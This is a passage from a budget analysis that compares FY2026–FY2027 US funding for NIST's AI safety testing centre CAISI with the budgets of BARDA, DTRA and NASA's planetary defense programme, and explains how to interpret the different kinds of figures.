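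The two versions differ in how they treat inflation. NIST's AI line would grow by $17.0m, from $56.0m to $73.0m. Of this, $0.947m would cover rising pay and prices across all of the agency's AI work, and $16.053m would fund new activity, all of it for CAISI. Adding both amounts to $11m gives exactly $28.0m, so the June slides apparently include the whole inflation adjustment in the centre's budget.

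If NIST divided the adjustment in proportion to existing budgets, CAISI would get just under $0.2m, for a total of about $27.2m. The $27m in the submission is therefore the better estimate. Press reports may use $28m for the same request.

NIST divides the new money between two activities:

- $11m for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to identify their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. This is new money, separate from the $11m that CAISI already has.
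- $5m for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, which NIST also describes as promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values".

In the detailed costing, CAISI would spend $5.1m of the $16.1m increase, a little under a third, on salaries and benefits for 34 new positions. Another $5.9m, just over a third, would go on research contracts, grants and services from outside the federal government. Equipment would take $1.8m, communications and utilities $1.9m, and smaller items the rest.

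NIST assumed that the new posts would be vacant for a quarter of the first year, since hiring takes time. It budgeted $3.7m for salaries that would cost $4.9m over a full year, so employing the same staff would cost about $1.2m more in FY2028, even without a pay rise.

NIST also set a target for the increase, which is to publish eight rapid testing and evaluation reports on advanced models in FY2027, rising to twelve by FY2029. At its current budget, it expects to publish four, rising to five. The number of reports is a weak measure of value, because a short test of one model's hacking ability counts the same as a long study of several risks.

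The White House's request to Congress would cut funding for most of NIST, and CAISI's expansion is the only programme increase the agency lists. The request would reduce NIST's laboratory funding by 14 per cent, from $843.9m to $729.2m, and end federal support for its network of advice centres for small manufacturers.

### The House and Senate bills

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed "up to $15,000,000" for CAISI in the report on its FY2027 bill, H.R. 8845, which it sent to the full House on 15 May. That would raise the ceiling by 50%, to slightly more than half of what the administration wanted.

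CAISI's testing work might not get the whole increase. The committee told NIST to use the same $15m to run a grant programme on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location, which could help detect smuggling. It set no amount for the grants. If they took $5m, CAISI would have $10m left for everything else, the same as its FY2026 ceiling.

The committee also gave NIST several new AI tasks. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, NIST would have to produce a voluntary framework for managing the security of AI systems in federal agencies, and guidance on the risks of open-source models. The committee ties the framework to CAISI's work and assigns the guidance to NIST generally. It specifies no separate funding for either, so some of the cost could come out of CAISI's $15m or the rest of the AI budget.

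The same bill would cut NIST's laboratory programmes to $725.4m, slightly below the administration's request, according to the June slides by Gates and Szakal. A higher ceiling for CAISI would give the centre more money only if NIST chose to spend it there while cutting about $118m from its laboratories. The House proposal is therefore weaker than a $15m floor, even before counting the cost of the grants.

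The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published the text of its Commerce-Justice-Science bill on 12 November. The text is marked as a draft for preparing a committee vote, so the bill had not advanced as far as the House bill. In its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the committee proposes $1.1bn for NIST as a whole and lists AI among the fields the money should support, but gives no figure for CAISI.

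If the Senate committee has a figure for the centre, it should be in the NIST section of the *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The summary omits CAISI, which is too small to feature among the highlights of an $81.1bn bill, so the committee may still have proposed funding for it. NIST's $1.1bn total does not help to estimate the centre's share, because it depends mostly on NIST's laboratories, buildings and manufacturing programmes and could rise or fall by $50m without any change to CAISI.

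The House and Senate totals could still change. According to a report linked from Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress still needed to settle the overall totals for FY2027. Those totals limit the spending in each of the twelve appropriations bills, including the one that funds NIST.

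Congress had not set CAISI's FY2027 budget by early December. At the stopgap's rate, a $10m programme gets about $2.0m up to 11 December, and an extension to 31 March would bring that to about $5.0m. Even if Congress then approved the full $27m, CAISI would have only half the fiscal year left to hire the new staff and sign the contracts. If Congress instead extended the stopgap for the whole year, as it did in FY2025, the centre would stay at $10m unless Congress wrote in an exception.

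### Proposals to authorize more money

Members of Congress have also proposed larger amounts in bills that would authorize spending on CAISI without providing the money. These bills come from different committees than appropriations bills do. For NIST, the House committee is Science, Space, and Technology, usually called House Science.

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorize $20m a year, twice the centre's FY2026 ceiling but less than the $27m that the administration requested for FY2027.

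Congress could appropriate $27m even if it authorized only $20m. House rules let a member object to an appropriation above the authorized amount, but the House routinely waives those rules for spending bills. Supporters of a smaller increase could still cite the $20m in negotiations.

A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100m a year. Obernolte also offered an amendment with a $100m figure, then withdrew it. Members sometimes do this to put an idea on record or win a promise of further talks when they expect to lose a vote. A withdrawn amendment doesn't change the bill, so its figure has even less standing than the one in the draft.

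Congress can appropriate much less than it authorizes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $17.8bn for the National Science Foundation in FY2026, but Congress appropriated about half of that, $8.75bn according to Federal Budget IQ. If Congress also appropriated half of CAISI's authorization, $20m a year would become about $10m, which the centre already has. One example from a different agency can't predict the outcome for CAISI, and a $10m centre is easier to fund in full than a $17.8bn foundation. But an authorization of $100m a year would not be a reason to expect a budget near $100m.

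H.R. 9363 could give CAISI the same protection from closure as BARDA by establishing the centre in law, even if the bill never led to extra money.

### How to tell which figure a headline is quoting

The quickest way to tell what kind of budget figure a source is quoting is to find out who issued or approved it. A figure from the White House or NIST is a request. One approved by the House Science Committee or the Senate Commerce Committee is an authorization. One from the House or Senate Appropriations Committee is a proposal for a spending bill. Even in an enacted appropriation, "up to" makes the figure a maximum.

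Budget figures also differ in whether they cover only CAISI or all of NIST's AI work. The amount helps to tell the two apart, because few of the figures overlap.

| Amount | What it most likely refers to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | CAISI's ceiling for FY2026 | In the statement accompanying the act |
| $11m | NIST's figure for CAISI in FY2026, or the new money requested for rapid testing | Agency figure, or request |
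| $15m | CAISI's ceiling in the House bill for FY2027, including chip-security grants | Committee proposal |
| $16m or $17m | The increase requested for FY2027, before or after inflation | Request |
| $20m a year | H.R. 9363 | Proposed authorization |
| $27m or $28m | CAISI's total in the FY2027 request | Request |
| $55m or $56m | All of NIST's AI work in FY2026 | Floor set by Congress, or NIST's own allocation |
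| $73m | All of NIST's AI work in the FY2027 request | Request |
| $100m | The draft Great American AI Act, or Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | Draft, or withdrawn |

A headline such as "House panel backs $20m for AI testing centre" probably refers to the House Science Committee, and the centre would receive nothing unless the appropriations committees later included the money in a spending bill. "House panel backs $15m" would refer to the Appropriations Committee's bill, which is closer to providing money. If a story says that Washington "is spending $55m on AI safety testing", the figure is the minimum for all of NIST's AI research, which is more than five times CAISI's budget.

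## The budgets of BARDA and DTRA

BARDA had $1,050m for FY2026 in the budget line under its name, and about $2.2bn across all the lines it manages. The total is $3.2bn with the Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of medicines and medical supplies that a different part of ASPR runs. DTRA gets its money through four defense accounts and has no single line for the whole agency. The closest figure to a total is its FY2025 cost, about $1.9bn.

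### BARDA's own line

BARDA's budget line pays for advanced research and development, up to approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The amounts through the FY2027 request come from ASPR's FY2027 *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*.

| Fiscal year | BARDA's line | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $950.0m | Final |
| 2024 | $1,015.0m | Final |
| 2025 | $1,015.0m | Final |
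| 2026 | $1,050.0m | Enacted |
| 2027 | $654.4m | Request |
| 2027 | **Missing** | House committee proposal |
| 2027 | **Missing** | Senate committee proposal |

BARDA's FY2025 budget was the same as the previous year's because Congress funded FY2025 through a full-year continuing resolution. For FY2026 Congress added $35m, or 3.4 per cent, bringing the budget to $1,050m. ASPR's operating plan for that year shows the same amount, whereas Congress's and NIST's figures for CAISI differ by $1m.

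BARDA's $1,050m budget line is large compared with an AI safety institute's budget, but it is 0.5% of the $209.9bn in base discretionary funding that the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends in the FY2027 Labor-HHS-Education bill.

About a tenth of the budget line, $105.7m in FY2026, pays for federal salaries and expenses. The administration wants to move this money elsewhere in FY2027, which makes the proposed cut look larger than it is.

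### A cut of $396m or $290m

The FY 2027 request would cut BARDA's line by $395.6m, from $1,050.0m to $654.4m. It would also create a Program Management and Operations line, from which ASPR would pay most of its federal staff, including BARDA's. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*, a short public summary, gives the $395.6m cut and an estimated $105m for the salaries and expenses that would move to the new line.

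Adding the salaries back to the FY2027 figure or taking them out of the FY2026 figure makes the years comparable.

| | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA's line as printed | $1,050.0m | $654.4m | −$395.6m (−37.7%) |
| With salaries in both years | $1,050.0m | $760.1m | −$289.9m (−27.6%) |
| Without salaries in either year | $944.3m | $654.4m | −$289.9m (−30.7%) |

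Both methods give a cut of $289.9m, but the percentages differ because the starting amounts differ. Subtracting the summary's rounded $105m transfer from $395.6m gives about $291m, but the exact transfer is $105.651m, so $289.9m is more accurate. A headline could truthfully give the cut as 28, 31 or 38 per cent, although the 38 per cent figure counts the salary transfer as a loss.

The same transfer lowers the stockpile's budget line by $61.8m, from $1,000.0m to $938.2m, but its programme money doesn't change. The accounting change therefore explains all of the stockpile's apparent cut and about a quarter of BARDA's.

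Two other numbers in these documents are easy to misread. The new management line would receive $289.8m, almost exactly the size of BARDA's like-for-like cut, but this is a coincidence, since the line would also pay for the stockpile's staff, emergency operations and policy work. The public summary mistakenly lists ASPR's FY2025 total of $3,627.6m in the FY2026 column. The correct FY2026 total is $3,692.6m, which makes the proposed cut to ASPR as a whole $355.5m.

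Moving the salaries could still affect BARDA, because its staff money would no longer have a fixed place in its own budget. ASPR describes its division of the new line as a current estimate that its leaders may change, so it could give BARDA more or less than $105.7m for staff.

ASPR's main output target for FY2027 is four newly licensed products, the same as for FY2026, despite the smaller budget request. BARDA reached ten in FY2025, but some of these may have had emergency supplemental funding, since ASPR's count includes products supported by either annual or supplemental money. Approvals also depend on contracts from several earlier years, so dividing a year's appropriation by its approvals would give a misleading cost per product, and a budget cut might not reduce approvals for years.

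### Congress and the FY2027 request

The House Appropriations Committee considered its own FY2027 Labor-HHS bill in June (*Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its Labor-HHS-Education bill on 16 November, with an explanatory statement. The House committee's report and the Senate statement are the places to look for the two figures missing from the first table.

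Last year's appropriation is a reason not to treat this year's request as a forecast. The administration requested $2,825.9m for all of ASPR in FY2026. The House proposed $3,509.6m and the Senate $3,616.6m, and Congress provided $3,692.6m, 31 per cent above the request. Congress could accept more of the cuts this time.

Until Congress decides, the stopgap provides about $207m for BARDA's budget line up to 11 December, or about $524m if it runs to 31 March. The larger sum would be 69 per cent of the administration's full-year request, including salaries. If Congress then accepted that request, BARDA would have about $237m for the second half of the year.

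### BioShield, influenza and the stockpile

BARDA also manages Project BioShield and most of the government's spending on countermeasures for pandemic influenza. The table adds one budget line at a time and includes salaries in each FY2027 figure so that the years can be compared.

| Lines included | FY2025 | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA's own line | $1,015.0m | $1,050.0m | $760.1m |
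| Plus Project BioShield | $1,840.0m | $1,900.0m | $1,485.1m |
| Plus pandemic influenza | $2,148.0m | $2,208.0m | $1,793.1m |
| Plus Strategic National Stockpile | $3,128.0m | $3,208.0m | $2,793.1m |

In FY2026, the widest total is about three times the narrowest. The better figure for what Congress gave BARDA for research is $1,050m, and the better figure for the money BARDA's managers are responsible for is $2,208m.

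Project BioShield had $850m in FY2026, and the administration wants $725m for FY2027, the same amount it requested last year. BioShield has tighter rules than BARDA's research line. BARDA can use it only against threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally found to endanger the country. The 17 such threats include anthrax, smallpox and nuclear attack.

The pandemic influenza line is $308.0m in all three years. Of this, $280m never expires, so BARDA can hold that money until it knows which flu strains are spreading. The line pays for vaccine stockpiles and factory readiness as well as new products. The FY2025 figure in ASPR's operating plan is $315.0m because Congress sent $7.0m of that year's money to another health department office.

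The case for including the stockpile is weaker, because BARDA does not run it and neither AISI nor CAISI has a similar reserve to maintain. The stockpile held about $11.9bn of goods in FY2025, and much of its yearly budget pays to replace expired products and store the rest. Closing three warehouses freed almost $38m that year.

Leaving out the stockpile can distort a trend. BioShield makes only the first purchases of a product, and the stockpile usually takes over after FDA approval. In the government's latest multi-year plan, for example, BioShield's spending on anthrax vaccine falls from $50m in FY2025 to zero in FY2026, while the stockpile spends $30m a year on it throughout. Someone looking only at BioShield's figures could think the government had stopped buying the vaccine. ASPR expects the stockpile to take over up to eleven more products by FY2029, and each could make BioShield look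 smaller in the same way.

### Where the $1.8bn figure comes from

That plan, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), covers medical products for health emergencies at ASPR, the National Institutes of Health, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from FY2025 to FY2029. The law requires an update by 15 March every year, but ASPR published this one in July 2026, more than two years after the last.

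The figure of $1.8bn a year comes from the plan, which gives BARDA $1,783m for FY2026. The plan lists about 30 rows of BARDA spending and labels each with its funding source, so the total can be broken down by source.

| Funding source | FY2025 in the plan | FY2026 in the plan | FY2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA's own line | $1,015m | $750m | $1,050m |
| Project BioShield | $825m | $725m | $850m |
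| Pandemic influenza | $308m | $308m | $308m |
| Total | $2,148m | $1,783m | $2,208m |

The $1.8bn includes all three lines that BARDA manages but not the stockpile, which has its own rows. The figure is out of date because ASPR used the president's request for FY2026, although Congress had enacted the actual amounts several months before the plan came out. The enacted total is $425m (24 per cent) higher.

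The FY2027 request for the same three lines is $1,793m with salaries added back, so "$1.8bn" could refer to either year's request. The requests for BARDA's own line are also close, at $750m for FY2026 and $760m for FY2027 with salaries. The administration is requesting about as much as it did a year ago, and the large cut is relative to what Congress provided in between.

### A need of $13.7bn

The plan puts BARDA's needs for FY2027 at $13,735m, nearly eight times the request. John Knox, who leads ASPR, writes in his covering letter that the plan does not replace the amounts in the president's budget. The estimates for FY2027 to FY2029, described in the plan as "professional judgement", do not account for competing priorities.

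| Funding source | FY2027 request, with salaries | FY2027 need in the plan | Need divided by request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA's own line | $760m | $7,201m | 9.5 |
| Project BioShield | $725m | $1,602m | 2.2 |
| Pandemic influenza | $308m | $4,930m | 16.0 |
| Total | $1,793m | $13,735m | 7.7 |

The three amounts in the need column add up to $2m less than the printed total because the plan rounds every row.

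Pandemic influenza and "threat-agnostic" products make up 71 per cent of BARDA's estimated need for FY2027. Threat-agnostic products would work against many different diseases, perhaps including some that nobody has identified yet. The plan has only $43m for them in FY2026, but estimates a need of $4,861m in FY2027, $1,048m in FY2028 and $2,867m in FY2029. BARDA's total need goes from $13.7bn in FY2027 to $8.5bn in FY2028 and $11.0bn in FY2029, so FY2027 is the most expensive year and shouldn't be treated as typical.

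The four health agencies estimate that they need $66.9bn in total over the five years. If funding stays at the level of the FY2026 request, they estimate a gap of $33.5bn, of which BARDA accounts for $27.9bn. That baseline is outdated, but using BARDA's enacted FY2026 level from FY2027 onwards would reduce its gap by only about $1.3bn.

It is harder to judge how much weight the need deserves. The people who made the estimate know the products and their costs better than outsiders do, but they work for the agencies that would receive the money, and nobody asked them to compare the value of a flu vaccine with that of, say, cancer research. Past budgets also had some influence on the estimates. ASPR reduced its earlier figures for restocking four anthrax, smallpox and Ebola products, partly because they were inconsistent with what Congress had historically provided.

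The plan is reasonable evidence that BARDA's experts would spend several times the agency's current budget. It doesn't show that $13.7bn would be good value, and that figure isn't comparable to AISI's allocation or CAISI's ceiling, which are sums that governments have set aside.

### How much of BARDA's money is for biodefense

BARDA is mainly a biodefense agency, but about a fifth of its research and BioShield money goes to other threats. In the plan's FY2025 rows, those two lines include $108m for chemical threats, $141m for radiological and nuclear threats, and $145m for burn and blast injuries, such as those from a nuclear explosion, which adds up to $394m out of $1,840m.

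Another $297m went to antibiotics and other products against drug-resistant bacteria. These could matter greatly after a biological attack, but they also treat everyday infections in hospitals, so a strict count of spending on protection against rare disasters might include only part of this sum.

The plan sets aside $49m of BARDA's FY2025 money, about 2 per cent of the $2,148m, for a health department charge that funds activities outside medical countermeasures. This is too little to change a comparison with the AI institutes.

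### DTRA's four accounts

The Defense Department budgets DTRA by type of spending, in accounts that cover many agencies. The operations account pays for running costs, including inspections and support for commanders. The research account pays for new technology, and the procurement account pays for equipment. Cooperative Threat Reduction, DTRA's work with partner countries, has its own account. DTRA's appropriation is the sum of its shares of these accounts.

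The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) lists nine DTRA lines in the research account alone, ranging from basic research to a data system for tracking threat networks and another for managing risks to important military sites. Adding them up requires care, as the basic research line shows. It fell 28 per cent, from $21.4m in FY2024 to $15.3m in FY2025, but the FY2024 figure included $7.0m that Congress had added for the behaviour of materials in extreme environments. Without that addition, the line rose from $14.4m to $15.3m.

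Transfers between budget lines can also cause double counting. In FY2024, about $0.6m moved from DTRA's basic research line to its separate line for small-business research. Adding the amount Congress enacted for basic research to the amount DTRA finally spent on small-business research would count that money twice, so all nine amounts have to come from the same stage of the budget.

| DTRA money | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 |
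|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Research: basic research line | $15.3m | $15.6m (request) | **Missing** |
| Research: the other eight lines | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Procurement | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Whole agency, gross cost | $1,935.5m | **Missing** | **Missing** |

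The table has too many gaps to total DTRA's enacted appropriations, which an exact comparison with BARDA would require. The figure for the whole agency is a cost, meaning the resources DTRA used during the year, regardless of which year's appropriation paid for them.

The FY2026 research book leaves its columns for FY2027 and later blank, so it offers no projection to fill the last column. The Senate committee released its FY2027 Defense bill on the same day as its Labor-HHS-Education bill. Any DTRA figure in the Defense bill needs extra care because the bill moves in $69bn from reconciliation.

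### What DTRA cost in FY2025

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's gross cost was $1,935.5m, according to its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025). It earned $61.3m by doing work for others, which leaves a net cost of $1,874.2m, about 3 per cent lower. The gross cost is the better measure of the size of the agency's activity, while the net cost shows what its own funding had to cover.

Gross cost fell by about $90m, or 4.4 per cent, from the year before. DTRA attributes the fall partly to lower spending on contract management and partly to fewer grants and a change of focus in some Cooperative Threat Reduction programmes.

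At the end of September 2025, DTRA had $1,634.2m at the Treasury that it had not paid out, equal to about ten months of its costs. The balance fell 8 per cent over the year, which the agency attributes to government-wide budget cuts. If appropriations have dropped, costs may not fully reflect this until FY2026 or later, so the $1.9bn cost figure could be somewhat higher than DTRA's latest appropriation.

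The total is fairly reliable. The accounting firm Kearney & Company gave DTRA's financial statements an unmodified opinion, the best possible result, for the second year in a row. But it also reported material weaknesses in how the agency records unpaid bills and tracks its obligations, so DTRA's obligation figures are less dependable for now.

DTRA reorganised its directorates on 1 October 2025, so its next financial report will use a different structure. Year-to-year comparisons will be more reliable for the whole agency than for a single directorate.

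### The biological and chemical part

Much of the $1.9bn has little to do with biological or chemical threats. DTRA helps keep US nuclear weapons safe and usable, models the effects of nuclear explosions, and advises commanders on attacking an enemy's weapons sites. In its FY2026 budget overview, the agency describes its research as focused mainly on China's weapons of mass destruction. Some of this work might make a catastrophic war less likely, but it differs from developing vaccines or testing AI models.

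DTRA's clearest biological work is in Cooperative Threat Reduction. Its Biological Threat Reduction Program helps 25 partner countries detect outbreaks and secure dangerous pathogens. In FY2025 it finished renovating a high-containment laboratory in Thailand. A separate chemical programme works in nine countries to destroy declared chemical weapons and protect materials that someone could use to make more. Other Cooperative Threat Reduction programmes deal with nuclear security, missiles and smuggling.

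The FY2025 financial report doesn't divide costs among these programmes, but the defense policy act for FY2024 gives an idea of the proportions. Congress authorized $351.0m for Cooperative Threat Reduction, including $228.0m for the biological programme and $16.4m for the chemical one. These are authorizations rather than recorded costs, and the recent change of focus may have altered the split. If the FY2025 amounts were similar, the biological and chemical programmes would together come to about $244m, or 13 per cent of DTRA's gross cost.

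The research lines are harder to divide because most combine nuclear, chemical and biological work under the heading of countering weapons of mass destruction. A fair split would require the project descriptions inside each line, and some projects, such as sensors that detect several kinds of weapon, would still belong to more than one category.

### Money that DTRA manages for another programme

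The largest source of US military funding for biological and chemical protection is the Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which is outside DTRA's own budget lines. The program develops and buys vaccines, detectors and protective equipment for US forces, and the Defense Department gives its research a separate volume of the budget. DTRA has managed the program's early research, called science and technology, since the agency was created. Other defense offices handle later development and purchases.

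Crediting DTRA with the whole programme would be wrong, since the agency doesn't decide how to spend most of the money. Leaving out the science money would also understate what DTRA's staff do. The most accurate approach is to show the science money on a separate row, labelled as managed for others. DTRA's costs may already include some of it, so anyone adding it to the $1.9bn should first check the notes to the agency's financial statements.

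DTRA's size therefore depends on the definition even more than BARDA's does. Counting only the two biological and chemical partnership programmes gives roughly $250m, while the whole agency, excluding managed funds, cost $1.9bn in FY2025, almost eight times as much. The $1.9bn figure can serve as DTRA's overall size in comparisons with the AI institutes if it is labelled "FY2025 cost".

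## NASA's planetary defense budget

NASA's planetary defense budget was roughly $340m for FY2026. Congress set aside $300m of that for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, and the other $40m or so is an estimate. FY2026 falls near the top of a short peak in spending. The budget averages about $180m a year over FY2026 to FY2030, and should drop to about $80m a year after the telescope is built.

### What the line pays for

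The budget line has two parts. The larger pays for the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Surveyor, which NASA plans to launch in June 2028. The smaller, Near-Earth Object Observations, pays for work with existing telescopes and data centres.

NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* lists what the smaller part of the budget supports. Two large surveys, Catalina and Pan-STARRS, search the sky for new objects, and four smaller telescopes called ATLAS look for asteroids that are close to hitting Earth. Observatories send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, and a second centre calculates orbits from them and checks for possible impacts. A radar at NASA's Goldstone station and an infrared telescope in Hawaii then help work out what the more worrying objects are like.

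Planning takes up little of the budget. NASA's planetary defense office studies ways to deflect or break up an asteroid, advises the agencies that would handle an emergency, and joins them in exercises. The most recent exercise described in the budget papers was a two-day session in April 2024. NASA does not give a separate amount for any of these activities.

Most of the effort goes into finding objects because many are still unknown. NASA has found over 96 per cent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across, but only about 45 per cent of those larger than 140 metres, which could devastate a region. It knows of more than 11,000 objects above 140 metres and estimates that over 13,000 are left to find.

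### How one telescope dominates the budget

NEO Surveyor will look for asteroids by the heat they give off as infrared light. Visible-light telescopes can miss dark asteroids and mistake small, shiny ones for large, dull ones. Infrared light gives a better measure of size. The spacecraft carries one instrument, a 50-centimetre telescope, and will observe from a point between Earth and the Sun.

NEO Surveyor's main survey lasts five years and should find at least two-thirds of the 13,000 undiscovered objects larger than 140 metres. Finding two-thirds, about 8,700, would bring the known total to nearly 20,000 out of 24,000, or 82 per cent. NASA expects to take about a decade after launch to pass the 90 per cent that Congress ordered in 2005.

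The table shows the budget that NASA published in 2025. It left the FY2025 column blank.

| Fiscal year | NEO Surveyor | Near-Earth Object Observations | Whole line | NEO Surveyor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (operating plan) | $255.7m | $41.0m | $296.7m | 86% |
| 2025 | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| 2026 (request) | $266.3m | $38.0m | $304.2m | 88% |
| 2027 (projection) | $305.5m | $40.8m | $346.3m | 88% |
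| 2028 (projection) | $37.1m | $44.0m | $81.0m | 46% |
| 2029 (projection) | $33.1m | $51.0m | $84.1m | 39% |
| 2030 (projection) | $33.0m | $41.0m | $74.0m | 45% |

NASA's planetary defense line falls by 77 per cent between FY2027 and FY2028 because NASA will have paid for most of the telescope's construction by then. The rest of the line grows slightly in FY2028. From FY2029, the telescope will cost about $33m a year to run.

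NASA estimated in 2025 that developing NEO Surveyor would cost $1,192.2m, 3 per cent less than the $1,228.6m it had budgeted when it approved the project. The agency attributed its lower FY2026 request to "excellent cost performance". The estimate for the instrument rose by $89.6m, or 40 per cent, but the estimates for the spacecraft, the launch and other project costs fell.

### The enacted figure for FY2026

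Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300.0m for FY2026, $33.7m more than the administration requested, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026), written for The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space science. The House bill had matched the request at $266.3m (American Geophysical Union [AGU], 2025), so the extra money came from the Senate or the final negotiations.

The $300m comes from the statement accompanying the act. Kiraly writes that the act requires agencies to follow that statement, which would make the figure more binding than most figures in such statements. The same act funds NIST, but CAISI's "up to $10m" would still be only a maximum.

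The enacted total for the whole planetary defense line is missing, but it can be estimated by adding the smaller part of the line, the ground-based work, to the $300m. The total would be $338m if that work received the requested $38.0m, or $341m if it stayed at the FY2024 level of $41.0m. Congress could have chosen a different amount, but even a change of a quarter would move the total by only about $10m.

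NASA's operating plan for FY2026 should contain the exact planetary defense budget. The agency had not released a spending plan by 20 April 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). Congress agreed to the initial operating plan in July, according to OpenOMB, a website that publishes the White House budget office's decisions on releasing funds. Under that plan, NASA moved $40.7m from human exploration into its science account. The money could have gone to any part of NASA's science work, so the transfer does not help determine the planetary defense total.

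### The figures for FY2027

NASA's $346.3m figure for FY2027 was a projection made a year in advance. The actual request, released on 3 April 2026, is much harder to use. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) found that NASA had left out the previous years' amounts that normally appear beside each request. It also counted 53 science missions that appeared to face cancellation. NEO Surveyor kept its funding, as did other missions close to launch.

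| Stage | NEO Surveyor, FY2027 | Whole line, FY2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection published in 2025 | $305.5m | $346.3m |
| Administration's request | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| House committee's bill | At least $283.7m | **Missing** |
| Senate committee's bill | **Missing** | **Missing** |

The administration requested $1,875.7m for planetary science as a whole, 26 per cent below the FY2026 level. Planetary defense would not necessarily be cut by the same percentage, because the administration protected some missions in the division and proposed to end others.

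The House Appropriations Committee specified "no less than" $283.7m for the telescope, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. Villafranca (2026) says in *FY2027 Appropriations Update* that the money is meant to keep the launch on schedule.

The House committee's FY2027 figure for the telescope is $16.3m less than Congress provided for FY2026, even though the project was supposed to be reaching its peak, because Congress had provided some of the money a year early. NASA's 2025 plan gave the telescope $571.8m across the two years. The enacted FY2026 money and the House's FY2027 figure total $583.7m, which is $11.9m more.

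The Senate Appropriations Committee proposes $24.9bn for NASA, about $0.5bn more than the House committee, but its summary has no figure for NEO Surveyor or planetary defense. Its explanatory statement may include one.

The stopgap law does less harm to the NEO Surveyor telescope than to a programme waiting to expand. At the FY2026 rate, the telescope would receive about $59m up to 11 December, or a total of about $150m up to 31 March if Congress extended the law to that date. A full year at that rate would provide $300m, which is more than the House committee's minimum and only $5.5m below the 2025 projection.

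### How the line grew

NASA spent about $4m on searching for near-Earth objects in FY2009. Its budget for this work reached about $40m in FY2014, as the agency paid for more observing time and analysis, and around $150m by FY2019. In FY2024 it was $296.7m, more than seventy times the FY2009 amount, not adjusted for inflation.

Most of the growth after FY2014 came from spacecraft. The first, DART, cost about $325m over several years, including launch and operations. Developing NEO Surveyor costs almost four times that.

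A launch date can greatly affect the budget, as it did in the years between the two missions. In its FY2023 request, the Biden administration proposed about $40m for NEO Surveyor, far below earlier plans, and a launch about two years later than intended. Congress provided about $90m. The delay made that year's planetary defense budget look small and moved spending on the same telescope into the years that now look large.

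Funding for the ground-based work is much steadier, averaging about $43m and staying between $38.0m and $51.0m in every year for which NASA's table gives a figure. A fifteen-year average of the whole budget line would combine this work with DART, part of NEO Surveyor and an early period when the programme barely had a budget. That average would describe the history reasonably well but understate what the US now pays for planetary defense.

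### A peak year or an average

The size of NASA's effort depends heavily on which years are counted.

| Measure | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Peak year, FY2027, in the 2025 projection | $346.3m |
| FY2026, estimated from the enacted telescope figure | About $338m |
| Average of FY2026 to FY2030, from the 2025 request | $177.9m |
| Average over the telescope's life, with ground-based work | About $166m |
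| Average of FY2028 to FY2030, after most of the building | $79.7m |

The life-of-telescope figure starts from the $1,192.2m development cost and adds five years of operation at about $33m each, or about $1,357m in total. NASA approved the project for development in November 2022 and expects the mission to end in September 2033, a span of eleven fiscal years. Dividing the total by eleven gives about $123m a year, and the ground-based work adds $43m.

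This is close to the five-year average, even though the two calculations cover different periods. Newer figures change the five-year average only slightly: using the estimated FY2026 total raises it to $185m, and also using the House committee's FY2027 minimum for the telescope brings it to $180m. About $180m is therefore a reasonable estimate of the yearly cost.

Suppose a testing body has a steady budget of $60m a year. NASA's planetary defense budget would be almost six times as large in FY2027 but only 1.2 times as large in FY2030, even though the testing body's work would not have changed and NASA would be searching for asteroids with a better telescope.

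When one project with an end date makes up most of a programme's budget, this report's main figure is an annual average that covers both building and operating the project, with the base-year budget beside it. Otherwise, the report gives only the base-year budget. Planetary defense needs both figures, an average of about $180m and an FY2026 budget of about $340m. BARDA's own line rose by about a tenth in total between FY2023 and FY2026, so its FY2026 appropriation is a fair guide to a normal year.

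There is a good argument for using the FY2026 figure alone, because it reflects what Congress was willing to provide in one year, as the other agencies' figures do. An average relies on projections that no Congress has approved, and it would be too low if NASA started another large planetary defense mission before 2030. But the FY2026 amount pays for a telescope that should work until at least 2033, so treating it as a yearly cost would count the telescope as if NASA bought a new one every few years.

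The average is better for comparing levels of effort over time, but the appropriation is more useful for questions about political priorities in a single year, such as how much Congress added to a request.

### What the line leaves out

Several US programmes help to find or study dangerous asteroids but appear under other budget headings:

- The National Science Foundation and the Energy Department paid for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. Its survey of the whole southern sky will find many near-Earth objects, but it also studies distant galaxies and dark matter, so there is no obvious way to assign a share of its cost to planetary defense.
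- The US Space Force runs a telescope at Exmouth in Australia, mainly to track satellites. NASA uses its asteroid data without carrying the telescope's full cost.
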